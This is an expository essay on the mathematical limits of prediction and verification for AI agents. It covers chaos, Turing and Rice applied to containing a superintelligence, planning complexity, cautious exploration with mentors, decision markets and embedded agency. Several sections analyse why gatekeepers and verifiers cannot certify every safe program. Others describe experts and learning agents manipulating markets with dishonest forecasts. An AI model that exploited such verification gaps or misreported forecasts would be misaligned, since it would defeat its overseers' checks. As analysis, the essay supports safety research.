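The argument depends on errors doubling faster at smaller scales. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to Lorenz's 1969 model is that it uses an equation for two-dimensional flow while emphasising results for a turbulence pattern usually associated with three dimensions. The smallest scales may also not be what limits forecasts in practice. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that large-scale errors dominated in simulations of two winter storms, which suggests that better measurements of large features could still improve forecasts. In 1975, Lorenz estimated an absolute limit of a few weeks for predicting day-to-day weather.

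When Palmer wrote, no one knew whether the limit follows rigorously from the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard description of fluid motion. He linked the question to the then-unsolved Millennium Prize problem about those equations, which an AI system has since solved. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that a smooth flow can, in finite time, develop a singularity, a point where its velocity becomes infinite. The proof does not by itself settle Lorenz's claim, because a singularity in one specially constructed flow does not establish that nearby states of the atmosphere must diverge within two weeks.

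Learned world models can fail to reproduce this sensitivity. Palmer describes an experiment in which Tobias Selz and George Craig made the initial differences between pairs of forecasts a thousand times smaller than usual. The differences grew rapidly in physics-based models, as Lorenz's argument implies, but not in Pangu, a weather model trained on past data. An agent that used such a model to test how much small errors matter would overestimate how predictable the weather is.

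### Why averages can stay predictable

Lorenz's doubling rule also shows that averages can be predictable even when individual values are not. For almost every starting value, the sequence spends equal time in equal parts of the range from 0 to 1, so its long-run average is 0.5. The value 0.3 is a rare exception because its sequence eventually alternates between 0.4 and 0.8. A small error changes the order in which values appear, but usually not how often they fall in each part of the range. Someone who needs only the average can therefore ignore the error.

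In his 1975 paper, Lorenz distinguished two kinds of climate prediction. The first is about what will happen in a particular period, such as whether next winter will be colder than normal. This may be possible because slowly changing features, such as sea temperatures, influence the weather. The second is about what would change under a given condition, such as a doubling of carbon dioxide. An agent comparing two actions often needs the second kind, because it needs to know how the pattern of outcomes would differ between the actions, not the weather on every future day.

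Averages are not always reliable, though. Lorenz noted that averaging cannot make an irregular series regular, so even averages become unpredictable far enough ahead. A system may also stay in one pattern for a very long time and then switch to another, making an average from the first period a poor guide to the second. Some decisions also depend on details that an average leaves out. A farmer can use the average rainfall in June to choose a crop, but a couple choosing a date for an outdoor wedding needs to know which days will be dry.

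### The halting problem and the program that does harm

In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. This limit holds even though programs seem easier to predict than weather, since an agent can read every line of a program before running it and a copy behaves just like the original.

Suppose a checker always gave the right answer about whether a program stops on a given input. Someone could then write a program $G$ that takes the code of any program and uses the checker to find out whether that program stops when given its own code. If the checker's answer is "stops", $G$ runs forever, and if the answer is "runs forever", $G$ stops. When $G$ is given its own code, it does the opposite of the checker's answer about it, so a checker that is always right cannot exist.

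The same result applies to predictions of harm. Given any program $M$ and input $w$, one can write a new program that runs $M$ on $w$ in isolation and then, if $M$ stops, does something harmful. This new program is safe exactly when $M$ never stops on $w$. A method that could tell whether any given program is safe could therefore tell whether any given program stops on a given input, which Turing proved impossible.

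*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example based on Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program tests 4, 6, 8 and so on, and opens a safe if it finds an exception. No exception is known below $4 \times 10^{18}$, so the program passes any feasible trial run, but certifying that it will never open the safe requires proving the conjecture.

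In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice generalised Turing's result to any property of what programs do, such as ever printing the number 7. If some programs have the property and others do not, no method can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has it. The theorem does not cover the text of the code, and it is easy to decide, for example, whether a program is longer than a hundred lines.

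### What the theorems imply about AI

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied these results to a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. They defined containment as stopping the AI's program whenever it would harm people and letting it run otherwise. Using the puzzle argument, they proved that no method can decide whether an arbitrary program will cause harm. Assuming that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any program, they concluded that nobody can compute how to contain one. They also used Rice's theorem to argue that people might be unable to tell whether a machine is superintelligent.

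The first step is sound, but it concerns a single method for all programs. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk pointed out in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that engineers need to judge only the particular programs they plan to run. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no method can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Engineers can also design a program so that its behaviour is easy to check. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, works for restricted programs such as train schedulers. But they argue that a superintelligence working on problems such as epidemics and poverty could not be restricted enough to verify.

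That may be true in practice, but the theorem does not prove it. It may be possible to prove that a machine is safe even if it can simulate any program. Suppose a computer can run any code that users give it but has no connection to a robot arm. Nobody can predict everything it will calculate, but it is easy to prove that it will never move the arm. Alfonseca and colleagues' own proof similarly assumes that the puzzle program does no harm while it runs in isolation. In its reply, the centre also suggests that an AI need not run arbitrary programs to solve the problems people care about, though it concedes that complex programs can still be hard to predict.

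Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that no method can check every AI model for alignment, but argue that designers can build models from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned with what people want. They would also require every model to stop after a finite number of steps. The theorems do not define "aligned", so the value of such a proof depends on the definition chosen.

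### Confirming harm is easier than confirming safety

Pérez-Acle examines what a gatekeeper can do if every verdict needs evidence that a machine can check in a finite time. If the rule is "never open the safe", the gatekeeper can confirm a violation by running the program until it opens the safe. But a safe that is still closed after a thousand steps may open on the next one. A method can therefore eventually identify every program that breaks the rule, but no method can approve every program that obeys it without also approving some that break it.

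For other rules, no method can fully confirm either that a program obeys the rule or that it breaks it. If a program must eventually answer every customer, answering the first hundred doesn't prove that it will answer the next, and a customer who has waited a long time may still get an answer. The same problem arises if a published report must not depend on a secret. Versions of the report produced with different secrets may match so far but differ later, and a version that seems to be missing a line may only be slower to publish it.

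A gatekeeper can still confirm that a program meets a requirement about visible behaviour if a finite record can settle this permanently, as with a requirement to publish a signed statement before doing anything else. Pérez-Acle recommends writing requirements in this form where possible. For a rule such as "never open the safe", a gatekeeper can approve only certain programs that are easy to prove safe. Some operating systems already do this with add-on programs, but they also reject some that would have been harmless. Another option is to block the forbidden action when the program attempts it, without forecasting the whole run. But the system must be able to recognise the action, and opening a safe is far easier to recognise than harming someone.

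### Time limits and ordinary programs

Real programs have time limits, and a time limit makes the question answerable. Running a program for an hour in isolation shows whether it will open the safe in that time. Pérez-Acle proved that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on its own code, then opens the safe if the verdict is "safe" and does nothing if the verdict is "unsafe". If the checker finishes early enough for the program to act on the verdict, the verdict is wrong.

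Pérez-Acle built such programs for eight checkers at eight time limits. The checker that simulated the program for the whole allotted time was right at all eight limits. The other seven, including one that simulated it for half the allotted time, were wrong at every limit.

Limited memory also makes safety decidable, but again the check is impractical. A program with $m$ bits of memory can be in at most $2^m$ different states, so if it has not opened the safe after that many steps, it must have repeated a state and will never open it. For 300 bits, $2^m$ is about $2 \times 10^{90}$, and Pérez-Acle proved that an always-correct checker's worst-case running time grows in proportion to $2^m$.

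Programs that defeat a checker are rare unless someone writes them to do so. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an 8-step trial missed 30.2%, a 16-step trial 2.9%, and a 32-step trial 0.2%. Trials of 64 steps missed only two unsafe programs across all lengths, and trials of 128 or more steps missed none.

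Pérez-Acle's result excludes programs whose true status the analysis could not settle, and these may well include the hardest cases. It also relies on random instructions, which differ from the code that people or AI systems write. Longer trials do not remove every kind of error. For the rule about secrets, up to 0.37% of the compliant programs failed even the longest trials, because they published the same endless report at different speeds depending on the secret.

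### Complexity and what a proof system can certify

A related argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a million random digits almost certainly have high complexity because the shortest way to describe them is to list them.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, encodes an AI system's input, its output and a safety policy as one string $x$. The paper proves that, for any sound proof system and any large enough $n$, the proof system cannot prove both that $x$ complies with the policy and that its Kolmogorov complexity is above $n$, meaning that no program of $n$ bits or fewer prints $x$. If it could, a program shorter than $n$ bits could search through all proofs, find the first one of such a statement,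 and print the $x$ it describes, which contradicts the proven statement.

Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above any given complexity does not follow. Gregory Chaitin proved in 1974 that such a system cannot prove high complexity, whatever the policy. This limit does not prevent it from proving compliance when the policy is easy to check. Suppose a policy requires a robot to move at less than one metre per second. The robot's camera images may be extremely complex, but a checker can certify every compliant case by comparing the robot's speed with the limit.

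Pérez-Acle has a sounder result about the size of the safe programs a rulebook misses. For any sound rulebook, someone can write a program that opens the safe if and only if the rulebook certifies the program as safe. A sound rulebook can never certify this program, so the program never opens the safe. The rulebook therefore misses a safe program that is only slightly longer than its own checking code.

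### The cost of exact planning

Even if every program is sure to stop, finding the best plan can take too long, especially when an agent cannot see the whole state. A plan must then specify an action for every possible history of observations. With two possible observations at each step, a plan of $H$ steps has $1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{H-1} = 2^H - 1$ decision points. With two possible actions at each point, there are $2^{2^H-1}$ possible plans, which is about two billion for five steps and $9 \times 10^{307}$ for ten.

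A large number of possible plans does not prove that planning is hard, because a clever algorithm need not try them all. Computer scientists instead classify problems by the time or memory that the best possible algorithm needs. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis published the basic results in 1987, and later researchers extended them to several agents and unlimited horizons. In the table, $P$ contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in time bounded by a power of the problem's size, and $PSPACE$ contains those it can solve with memory bounded in the same way. $NEXP$ is a larger class, in which even checking a proposed solution may take exponential time. A problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest in it.

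| Planning problem | Complexity | Has anyone proved that it is hard? |
|---|---|---|
| One agent sees the whole state | In $P$ | It is not hard in this sense |
| One agent sees part of the state; the horizon is no longer than the number of states | $PSPACE$-complete | Only if $P \ne PSPACE$, which nobody has proved |
| Two or more cooperating agents see different things; the horizon has a similar limit | $NEXP$-complete | Yes, without further assumptions |
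| One agent sees part of the state; the horizon is unlimited | Undecidable | Yes, without further assumptions |

The last entry in the table, from 1999 work by Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon, concerns whether any plan is worth more than an exact threshold. An approximate answer may be much easier to define. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, the rewards after step 459 total less than 1 out of a possible 100, so an agent can ignore them and plan over a finite horizon, though the calculation may still take far too long. All the hardness results in the table concern the worst case, so they do not rule out fast and exact planning for a particular robot in a simple warehouse.

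### Can anyone foresee the long-run effects of an ordinary act?

The philosopher James Lenman raised a broader worry in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). Consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences, and it usually counts all of them, however distant. Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman on a whim. A hundred generations later, one of her descendants is Adolf Hitler. The bandit could not have known this, but on the consequentialist view he may have acted wrongly.

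Lenman argues that people can foresee only a tiny part of the effects of their ordinary acts. Delaying someone by a minute can change when a child is conceived, and so which child is born. That child's life affects other people's, and the differences spread through later generations. If an act's rightness depends on all its effects, people almost never know which act is right. As in chaotic systems, a small change now alters the details of the distant future, but Lenman's argument does not require errors to grow at any particular rate.

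Lenman doubts that we can assume the unknown effects of an action cancel out. Helping a stranger might lead to the birth of a tyrant, and so might refusing to help, but ignorance may not justify treating the two possibilities as equally likely. Even if it does, he thinks the foreseeable effects give only a weak reason to act. He compares this to choosing a plan for the D-Day landings because it would save a dog from a broken leg, with no idea which plan would better serve the invasion.

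In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves accepts that people cannot know which act will turn out best, but argues that this need not prevent them from acting on expected value. One of the two cases she distinguishes is simple cluelessness, in which the agent has no evidence that the unknown effects favour one act over the other. For every story in which helping an old woman across the road leads to disaster, there is an equally plausible one in which leaving her to cross alone does. Greaves defends treating these possibilities as equally likely, so they cancel out when expected values are compared, and the agent can choose by the foreseeable benefit.

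For example, suppose helping brings a foreseeable benefit of 1, and each act also has unknown effects that average zero but have a standard deviation of a million. If the effects are independent and normally distributed, helping turns out better only 50.00003% of the time, but its expected value is higher by 1. In the terms used earlier, helping is correct on the evidence, although nobody could promise that it will be correct in hindsight.

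In complex cluelessness, the unknown effects do not cancel out. Suppose a donor is considering a charity that prevents deaths from malaria. Saving children may change the size of the future population. There are reasons to think a larger population would be good and others to think it would be bad, but they differ in kind, and the donor has no clear way to weigh them. If reasonable estimates of the long-run effect range from −50 to +50 for every unit of immediate benefit, the donor cannot tell which choice has the higher expected value.

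Greaves considers representing such uncertainty with a set of probability estimates instead of one. But if donating is better under some estimates and keeping the money is better under others, the donor cannot decide from the set alone. More computing power would not necessarily help, because the donor lacks evidence about which estimates to trust.

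## Mathematical limits that arise because the agent is part of what it predicts

Unlike a weather forecast, an agent's predictions affect what they predict. They determine the agent's actions, which affect both what happens next and what the agent observes. This creates limits that faster computers and better measurements cannot remove.

### Two doors

Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors that look alike. Behind one it will earn 1 per step forever, behind the other it will earn nothing, and it can't leave once it has gone through either door. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. If the agent picks the left door with probability $p$, it earns an average of $p$ per step in the world where the left door is the good one, and $1-p$ in the world where the right door is. At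 least one of these figures is 1/2 or less, so every policy loses at least half of the possible reward in at least one of the two worlds. A better world model cannot help, because both worlds fit everything the agent has seen before it chooses, and it can't undo the choice after seeing the result.

Most learning theory assumes that such traps do not exist. Richens and colleagues, for example, assumed that the agent can reach every state from every other, and other researchers return the agent to its starting point at regular intervals. Plaut and colleagues object that a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash, however well it drives afterwards.

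### Optimal from here on

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) uses a weaker standard that ignores past disasters and requires only that an agent eventually do as well as possible from whatever situation it is then in. An agent behind the wrong door meets this standard perfectly, because nothing it does there makes any difference. Lattimore and Hutter noticed this and thought it was probably unavoidable.

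Even this standard is hard to meet. Suppose that in one world, going up gives a reward of 1/2 and going down gives none. A good agent must eventually stop going down for long stretches. A second world is identical up to that point, but a long enough stretch of going down unlocks a reward of 1 forever. The agent never goes down for long enough to discover this, so it always falls at least 1/4 short of the best possible value. By this argument, no agent that follows a fixed rule without randomness can become optimal in every computable world.

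A weaker standard requires optimal behaviour only on average, so serious mistakes may continue forever as long as they become rare. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no computable rule of this kind meets this standard either. A world could run the agent's own program and reward only the action the agent does not take, the same trick used in the halting argument.

An agent that decides at random when to explore can meet the stricter standard. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes one called Inq, which is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. Inq meets the standard in every computable world, provided that its horizon is bounded. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, doubted whether even the milder standard was worth meeting. An agent can meet it by walking into a trap, and BayesExp, an earlier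 agent that meets it, has to take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) turned this doubt into a theorem in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. Suppose an agent tries some plan a hundred times without benefit and never tries it again. Everything it has seen is consistent with a computable world in which the next attempt would have brought the highest possible reward forever. An agent that is sure to become optimal in every computable world must therefore keep trying every plan, in every situation that keeps recurring, without end. If each attempt at one plan has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of survival is 37% after a hundred attempts and about 0.004% after a thousand.

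The agent avoids destruction only if it loses every real opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues treat this as incapacitation, because an agent with any power over the real world normally has such opportunities. They assume that the agent can't earn near-maximal rewards forever in the true world, since an agent that found a way to do so could stop exploring.

Under the theorem, the disaster is certain only over an unlimited lifetime, not by any particular date, and an agent can avoid it by giving up the guarantee. An agent that weighs the risks may sensibly decide that some things are not worth finding out. For example, one of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but he never tested it.

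### Pessimism about the unknown

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that is cautious in this way. The agent keeps its most probable world models, just enough of them that their probabilities add up to at least $\beta$, and picks the policy with the best worst-case result across those models. Such an agent would explore very little on its own, so it sometimes lets a mentor choose the action. The mentor can be a person or a program that people already trust. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and almost never needs to ask for help.

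The safety proof uses an imaginary disaster. For any event that has never happened, some model agrees with the true one until the event occurs and then pays nothing forever. No observation can refute this model beforehand. If it is among the models the agent plans for, causing the event looks worthless, and the agent does something else or calls the mentor. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is at most

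$$\frac{1-\beta}{c\,w},$$

where $w$ is the probability that the agent initially gives to the true world and $c$ is the probability of the disaster model as a fraction of $w$. If $w$ is one in a million and $c$ one in a thousand, keeping the risk below 1% requires a $\beta$ within $10^{-11}$ of 1. Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor could act alone for a while first, which would give the agent evidence for the true world and so raise $w$.

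The result assumes that the true world is one of the agent's models and that people can trust the mentor. In a complex world, the calculation is far beyond any computer. The proof applies equally to good and bad events, so an agent this cautious would also avoid being the first to cure a disease.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gets a similar effect with a simpler method. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that a reward of $-L$, a large loss, is possible. After it has received high rewards for a while, it expects that trying something new could gain it little and lose it a lot. It hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted value falls to −1 or below, and also at random, with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$, which is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000. The paper proves that at all but a shrinking fraction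 of steps, the agent does nearly as well as its best mentor would from the same position. This proof also assumes that one of the agent's models is exactly true.

### Asking for help

An agent with a mentor can still fail, because it has to know when to ask for help. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, without further assumptions, an agent either keeps asking at a steady rate or, in the worst case, is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty.

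This result no longer holds under two assumptions. First, the mentor's policy must belong to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. Second, an action the mentor took in one situation must be almost as safe in similar situations. Then, as the number of steps grows, both the agent's total risk of catastrophe beyond the mentor's and the share of steps on which it asks for advice approach zero. The second assumption is more likely to fail. Two mushrooms can look almost identical when only one is poisonous, and an agent that compares them by appearance would apply the mentor's advice about the safe one to the poisonous one.

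In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in worlds with irreversible actions. The agent's total shortfall against the mentor over $T$ steps grows no faster than about $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of features that describe a situation. Ignoring constants, the bound after a million steps is about 32,000 with one feature and about 534,000 with ten. The average shortfall per step goes to zero, but with many features this may take far longer than any real agent will run.

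*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) removes the need for a mentor by letting the agent abstain. The average regret of its cautious algorithm shrinks towards zero, as long as the situations the agent meets come from the same distribution. The agent at the two doors has no mentor and cannot abstain.

### Forecasts that nobody tests

After the warehouse robot takes the lift, it knows how the lift performed, but not whether it would have slipped on the ramp. It can check only its forecast for the action it chose. Leike and Hutter show how long an error in an untested forecast can last. They study AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable world and plans for the highest expected reward. AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of the actions it doesn't take.

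Leike and Hutter gave this agent a starting belief that any departure from a certain routine would probably bring zero reward forever. While the agent follows the routine, it sees no evidence against the belief, so the belief never weakens. In a task of guessing binary digits, the agent could stick forever to a routine that is right a third of the time, even though tossing a coin would be right half the time. Cohen and Hutter deliberately use the same mechanism in their pessimistic agent.

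The problem also affects anyone who pays for forecasts. In a decision market, proposed by the economist Robin Hanson, experts forecast the result of each option, the decision maker picks one, and only the forecasts for that option earn a score. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, gives the example of a manager who will hire one of two developers. The market's current forecast is a 60% chance of finishing on time for A and 80% for B. An expert thinks the true figures are 70% and 80%.

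Suppose the manager uses the quadratic scoring rule, a standard way of rewarding accuracy. An expert who believes the chance is $q$ and moves the forecast from $p_0$ to $p$ then expects to earn

$$2\left[(q-p_0)^2-(q-p)^2\right]$$

if that forecast counts. If the expert is honest, the manager hires B, whose forecast the expert did not change, so the expert earns nothing. If the expert falsely puts B at 50%, the manager hires A, and the expert expects to earn 0.02 for the correction to A's forecast.

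Chen and colleagues' remedy is to make the choice partly random. Suppose the manager hires the higher-rated developer with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, then divides the score by the probability of the hire that occurred. On average, each forecast then counts in full, regardless of which developer is more likely to be hired.

| Expert's report | Expected score if the manager always hires the higher-rated developer | Expected score with the random rule |
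|---|---|---|
| Honest: A 70%, B 80% | 0 | 0.02 |
| Dishonest: A 70%, B 50% | 0.02 | −0.16 |

They also proved that no payment scheme can do this without randomness. Suppose two experts disagree only about an option that the manager is certain not to choose. Any given report then earns both experts the same expected payment, so the scheme cannot make each of them strictly prefer their own honest report. Honest forecasts of every option can therefore earn strictly more than dishonest ones, in expectation, only if every option has some chance of being chosen.

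In the example, the random rule lowers the chance of finishing on time from 80% to 79%. The manager could hire the weaker developer only 1% of the time, but would then have to multiply the score for that hire by 100. The possible payout grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. If one option would be disastrous, a rule that keeps forecasts honest must still choose it occasionally.

Choosing at random sometimes has only a small downside. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a market on whether scientific findings will hold up, in which organisers randomly pick which studies to repeat. Each study has the same 5% chance of selection, which does little harm even if an uninteresting study is repeated, and bets on a selected study pay twenty times as much.

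Random choice also removes a subtler error. Overcoming Bias' *Decision Selection Bias* discusses a market where traders bet on a company's share price if it dismisses its chief executive. If the board knows more than the traders, a dismissal may signal hidden trouble, so the shares could be worth less after a dismissal even if the dismissal itself raises their value.

Other schemes avoid randomness in exchange for weaker guarantees. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, showed that a decision maker who wants the highest expected value can get an honest recommendation from a single expert. One way is to pay the expert a share of the result, which gives the expert a reason to name the best option but no strict reason to be accurate about the rejected ones. Wang and Pfeiffer, in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules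 in Decision Markets*, propose scoring forecasts against substitutes for the missing outcomes, so the payments are only as good as the substitutes.

Agents can manipulate a decision market without ruining the decision. In the simulations of *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022), learning agents soon reported accurately under a random decision rule. Under a deterministic rule they manipulated the market, but the resulting decisions were often surprisingly good.

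### Forecasts that change their outcome

A forecast can also alter the event it describes. Suppose a navigation service announces how full a road will be, and drivers avoid roads that they expect to be busy. If the service announces a fraction $p$ of the road's capacity, the actual fraction is

$$f(p) = 0.9 - 0.8p.$$

An announcement of 90% leaves the road only 18% full, so the forecast defeats itself. An announcement of 50% comes true.

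In 1954, Herbert Simon, writing about election polls, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about economic forecasts, showed that an accurate announcement exists whenever people's reaction to it is continuous. If the announcement and the outcome are both numbers from 0 to 1, the outcome cannot be below an announcement of 0 or above an announcement of 1. Because the outcome changes continuously with the announcement, the two must be equal at some value, called a fixed point. But if every driver takes the road when the announced share of drivers expected to take it is below 50%, and every driver avoids it otherwise, the actual share jumps from 100% to 0% and never matches the announcement.

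The forecaster may not know how people will react. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Juan Perdomo and colleagues studied what happens when a forecaster simply keeps retraining on the results of its last forecast. On the road, the announcements would run 90%, 18%, 76%, 30% and so on, with the distance from 50% shrinking by a fifth each time. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles on a single stable forecast if

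$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly the data shift when the forecast changes, $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the penalty for errors, and $\beta$ is a limit on how fast the slope of that penalty can change (this $\beta$ is unrelated to Cohen and Hutter's). If the penalty is half the squared error, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 1. The drivers' $\varepsilon$ is 0.8, so the condition holds. If drivers instead reacted so that $f(p) = 1-p$, the announcements would alternate between 90% and 10% forever.

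A stable forecast can lead to a bad outcome. If a bank's customers hear that it has a 5% chance of failing, most may leave their money where it is, and the chance may really be 5%. If they hear 95% instead, they may rush to withdraw, which may raise the chance to 95%. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated and earn the same expected quadratic score, so a system that selects forecasts only for accuracy would not favor the one that makes the bank likely to survive.

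People with power over the result can also complicate prediction. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a model of a prediction market that has good equilibria only when some of the decision makers are unlikely to trade in it.

### The five-and-ten problem

Planners such as the controllers in the first section have a world model that takes the action as an input, so they can compare alternatives by entering each one in turn. This is harder for an agent that reasons from a description of the whole world, including its own program. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant explain why in *Embedded Agency* (2019), an account of agents that are part of their environment.

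In their example, an agent can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar note. It searches for proofs of what each choice would bring and takes the note with the higher proved payoff. Let $P$ be the statement "If the agent takes the five, it gets 5, and if it takes the ten, it gets 0."

Suppose the agent found a proof of $P$. It would take the five and get 5, so the first half of $P$ would be true. The second half would also be true, because in ordinary logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, and the agent would not take the ten. So if $P$ has a proof, $P$ is true. The agent can prove this from its own program. By Löb's theorem (1955), a system that can prove "if $P$ has a proof, then $P$" can also prove $P$. A proof of $P$ therefore exists, and if the search finds it first, the agent takes the five.

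The statement "if the agent takes the ten, it gets 0" is logically true, but it is a false forecast of what the agent would have received by taking the ten. The agent never discovers the error because the forecast led it not to take the ten, which left the forecast untested.

Vladimir Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) repairs this with a rule called "playing chicken with the universe". If the agent ever proves that it will not take some action, it takes that action immediately. The agent can prove that the ten pays 10, so a proof that it pays 0 would let the agent prove that it will not take the ten. The agent would then take the ten, making the proved statement false. The misleading proof therefore cannot exist if the proof system proves only truths. However, Slepnev's agent needs an oracle that solves the halting problem, which no real machine can have.

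A more practical repair is to have the agent occasionally take each action at random, so that it cannot be certain of its choice and gathers evidence about both notes. If one of the actions is a trap, however, the agent will sometimes take it, as with random choice in a decision market. The repair also assumes that an action has the same results whether the agent takes it at random or on purpose. In Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019), a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it for a bad reason, such as a random experiment. Every experiment ends in an explosion, so the agent learns not to cross, even though it could have crossed safely for a good reason. An agent that relies on proofs also refuses to cross, by an argument much like the one about the notes.

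The underlying question is what an agent should mean by the result of an action it will not take. Demski and Garrabrant treat this as an open problem.

### When every hypothesis is false

An agent also has less memory than the world, which contains the agent's memory and everything else. Unless the world is very repetitive, the agent cannot hold an exact model of it. The probability $w$ of the true world in Cohen and Hutter's bound is then zero, so the bound guarantees nothing.

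More computing power does not automatically solve this. AIXI considers every computable world, but AIXI itself is not computable, so its hypotheses may not include a world that contains a second AIXI. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein constructed a class of worlds that includes the agents reasoning about them, but these agents rely on an idealised oracle.

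Some results cover agents whose hypotheses are all false. In 1966, Robert Berk proved that, with independent observations and under fairly mild conditions, a Bayesian learner's belief concentrates on the hypothesis closest to the truth, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. But the closest hypothesis can still lead to the wrong decision. Suppose the warehouse robot considers only two values for the chance of slipping on the ramp, 5% and 30%, when the true value is 10%. After ten slips in a hundred recorded trips, the evidence favours 5% by about 14,000 to 1.

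At a 5% slip rate, the ramp appears to be worth 7.5 and the lift 6, so the robot takes the ramp. The ramp is really worth 5, so the robot loses an average of 1 per trip compared with taking the lift, and more trips make it more certain of the 5% hypothesis. The 30% hypothesis predicts slips much less accurately but would have led the robot to take the lift.

An agent's beliefs may never settle if its actions affect the data it learns from. Yaw Nyarko (1991) gave an example of a seller with a mistaken model of demand who switches between two prices forever, because the sales at each price make the other look better. Beliefs can also settle on hypotheses that lead to poor actions. Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo (2016) defined a *Berk–Nash equilibrium*, in which the agent's action is the best one under its beliefs, and those beliefs fit the data that the action produces as well as any hypothesis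 the agent considers. The agent then has no reason to change, even if another action would be far better.

Research on prediction with expert advice takes a different approach and does not need a true hypothesis. The agent keeps $N$ models, shifts weight towards those that have done well, and compares its total loss with that of the best model in hindsight. If losses lie between 0 and 1, a standard method keeps its expected extra loss over $T$ rounds to at most

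$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,T\ln N},$$

whatever the world does. With a hundred models and 10,000 rounds, that is about 152, or 0.015 per round. If all the models are bad, though, the agent only has to do about as well as the least bad one.

This guarantee also compares the models on the events that occurred, but following another model might have led to different events. Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari (2012) proved that when the comparison includes these effects, no agent can guarantee that its average regret will approach zero in a world with unlimited memory. In such a world, the first action can determine every later loss, as in the example of the two doors.

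Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, lets each hypothesis describe only part of the world. A hypothesis might specify that the lift always works and leave open everything about the ramp. The agent then plans for the worst case that fits the hypothesis. If the agent can learn the class of hypotheses safely and one of them is true, it eventually does about as well as that hypothesis can guarantee. This requires less than an exact model of the world, but a very incomplete hypothesis may guarantee very little.

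## Proofs of safety that hold relative to a model

Engineers often prove that a system stays safe as long as its surroundings behave as a model predicts. This is narrower than proving that an agent will act well in every possible world, which nobody can do. Some researchers think model-based proofs could make AI safe by design.

### Safe by construction

In *EP20* (2025), an interview on the podcast The Information Bottleneck, LeCun argued that an agent is "intrinsically safe" if it predicts the consequences of its actions and optimises them under guardrails. By design, such an agent acts only on plans that it predicts will satisfy the guardrails. A language model trained to refuse dangerous requests, by contrast, may still comply with one that its training did not cover.

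In *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) puts guardrails on the predicted states along a rollout, much as model predictive control keeps states within set limits. In simplified notation, every predicted state $\hat s_k$ must satisfy $G(\hat s_k) \le 0$, where $G$ is positive for any state that breaks a guardrail. The lecture also describes the guardrails as costs, which offer weaker protection. A planner that adds a guardrail cost to the task cost may break the guardrail if doing so lowers the task cost enough, so only a hard limit supports the claim of safety by construction.

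Even a hard limit applies to predicted states, so it keeps the real states safe only if the model predicts them well enough and $G$ identifies every dangerous state. LeCun's preferred models make this harder to check, because they predict in an abstract representation that leaves out irrelevant or unpredictable details. If a film of water on the floor is one of the missing details, no guardrail can account for it.

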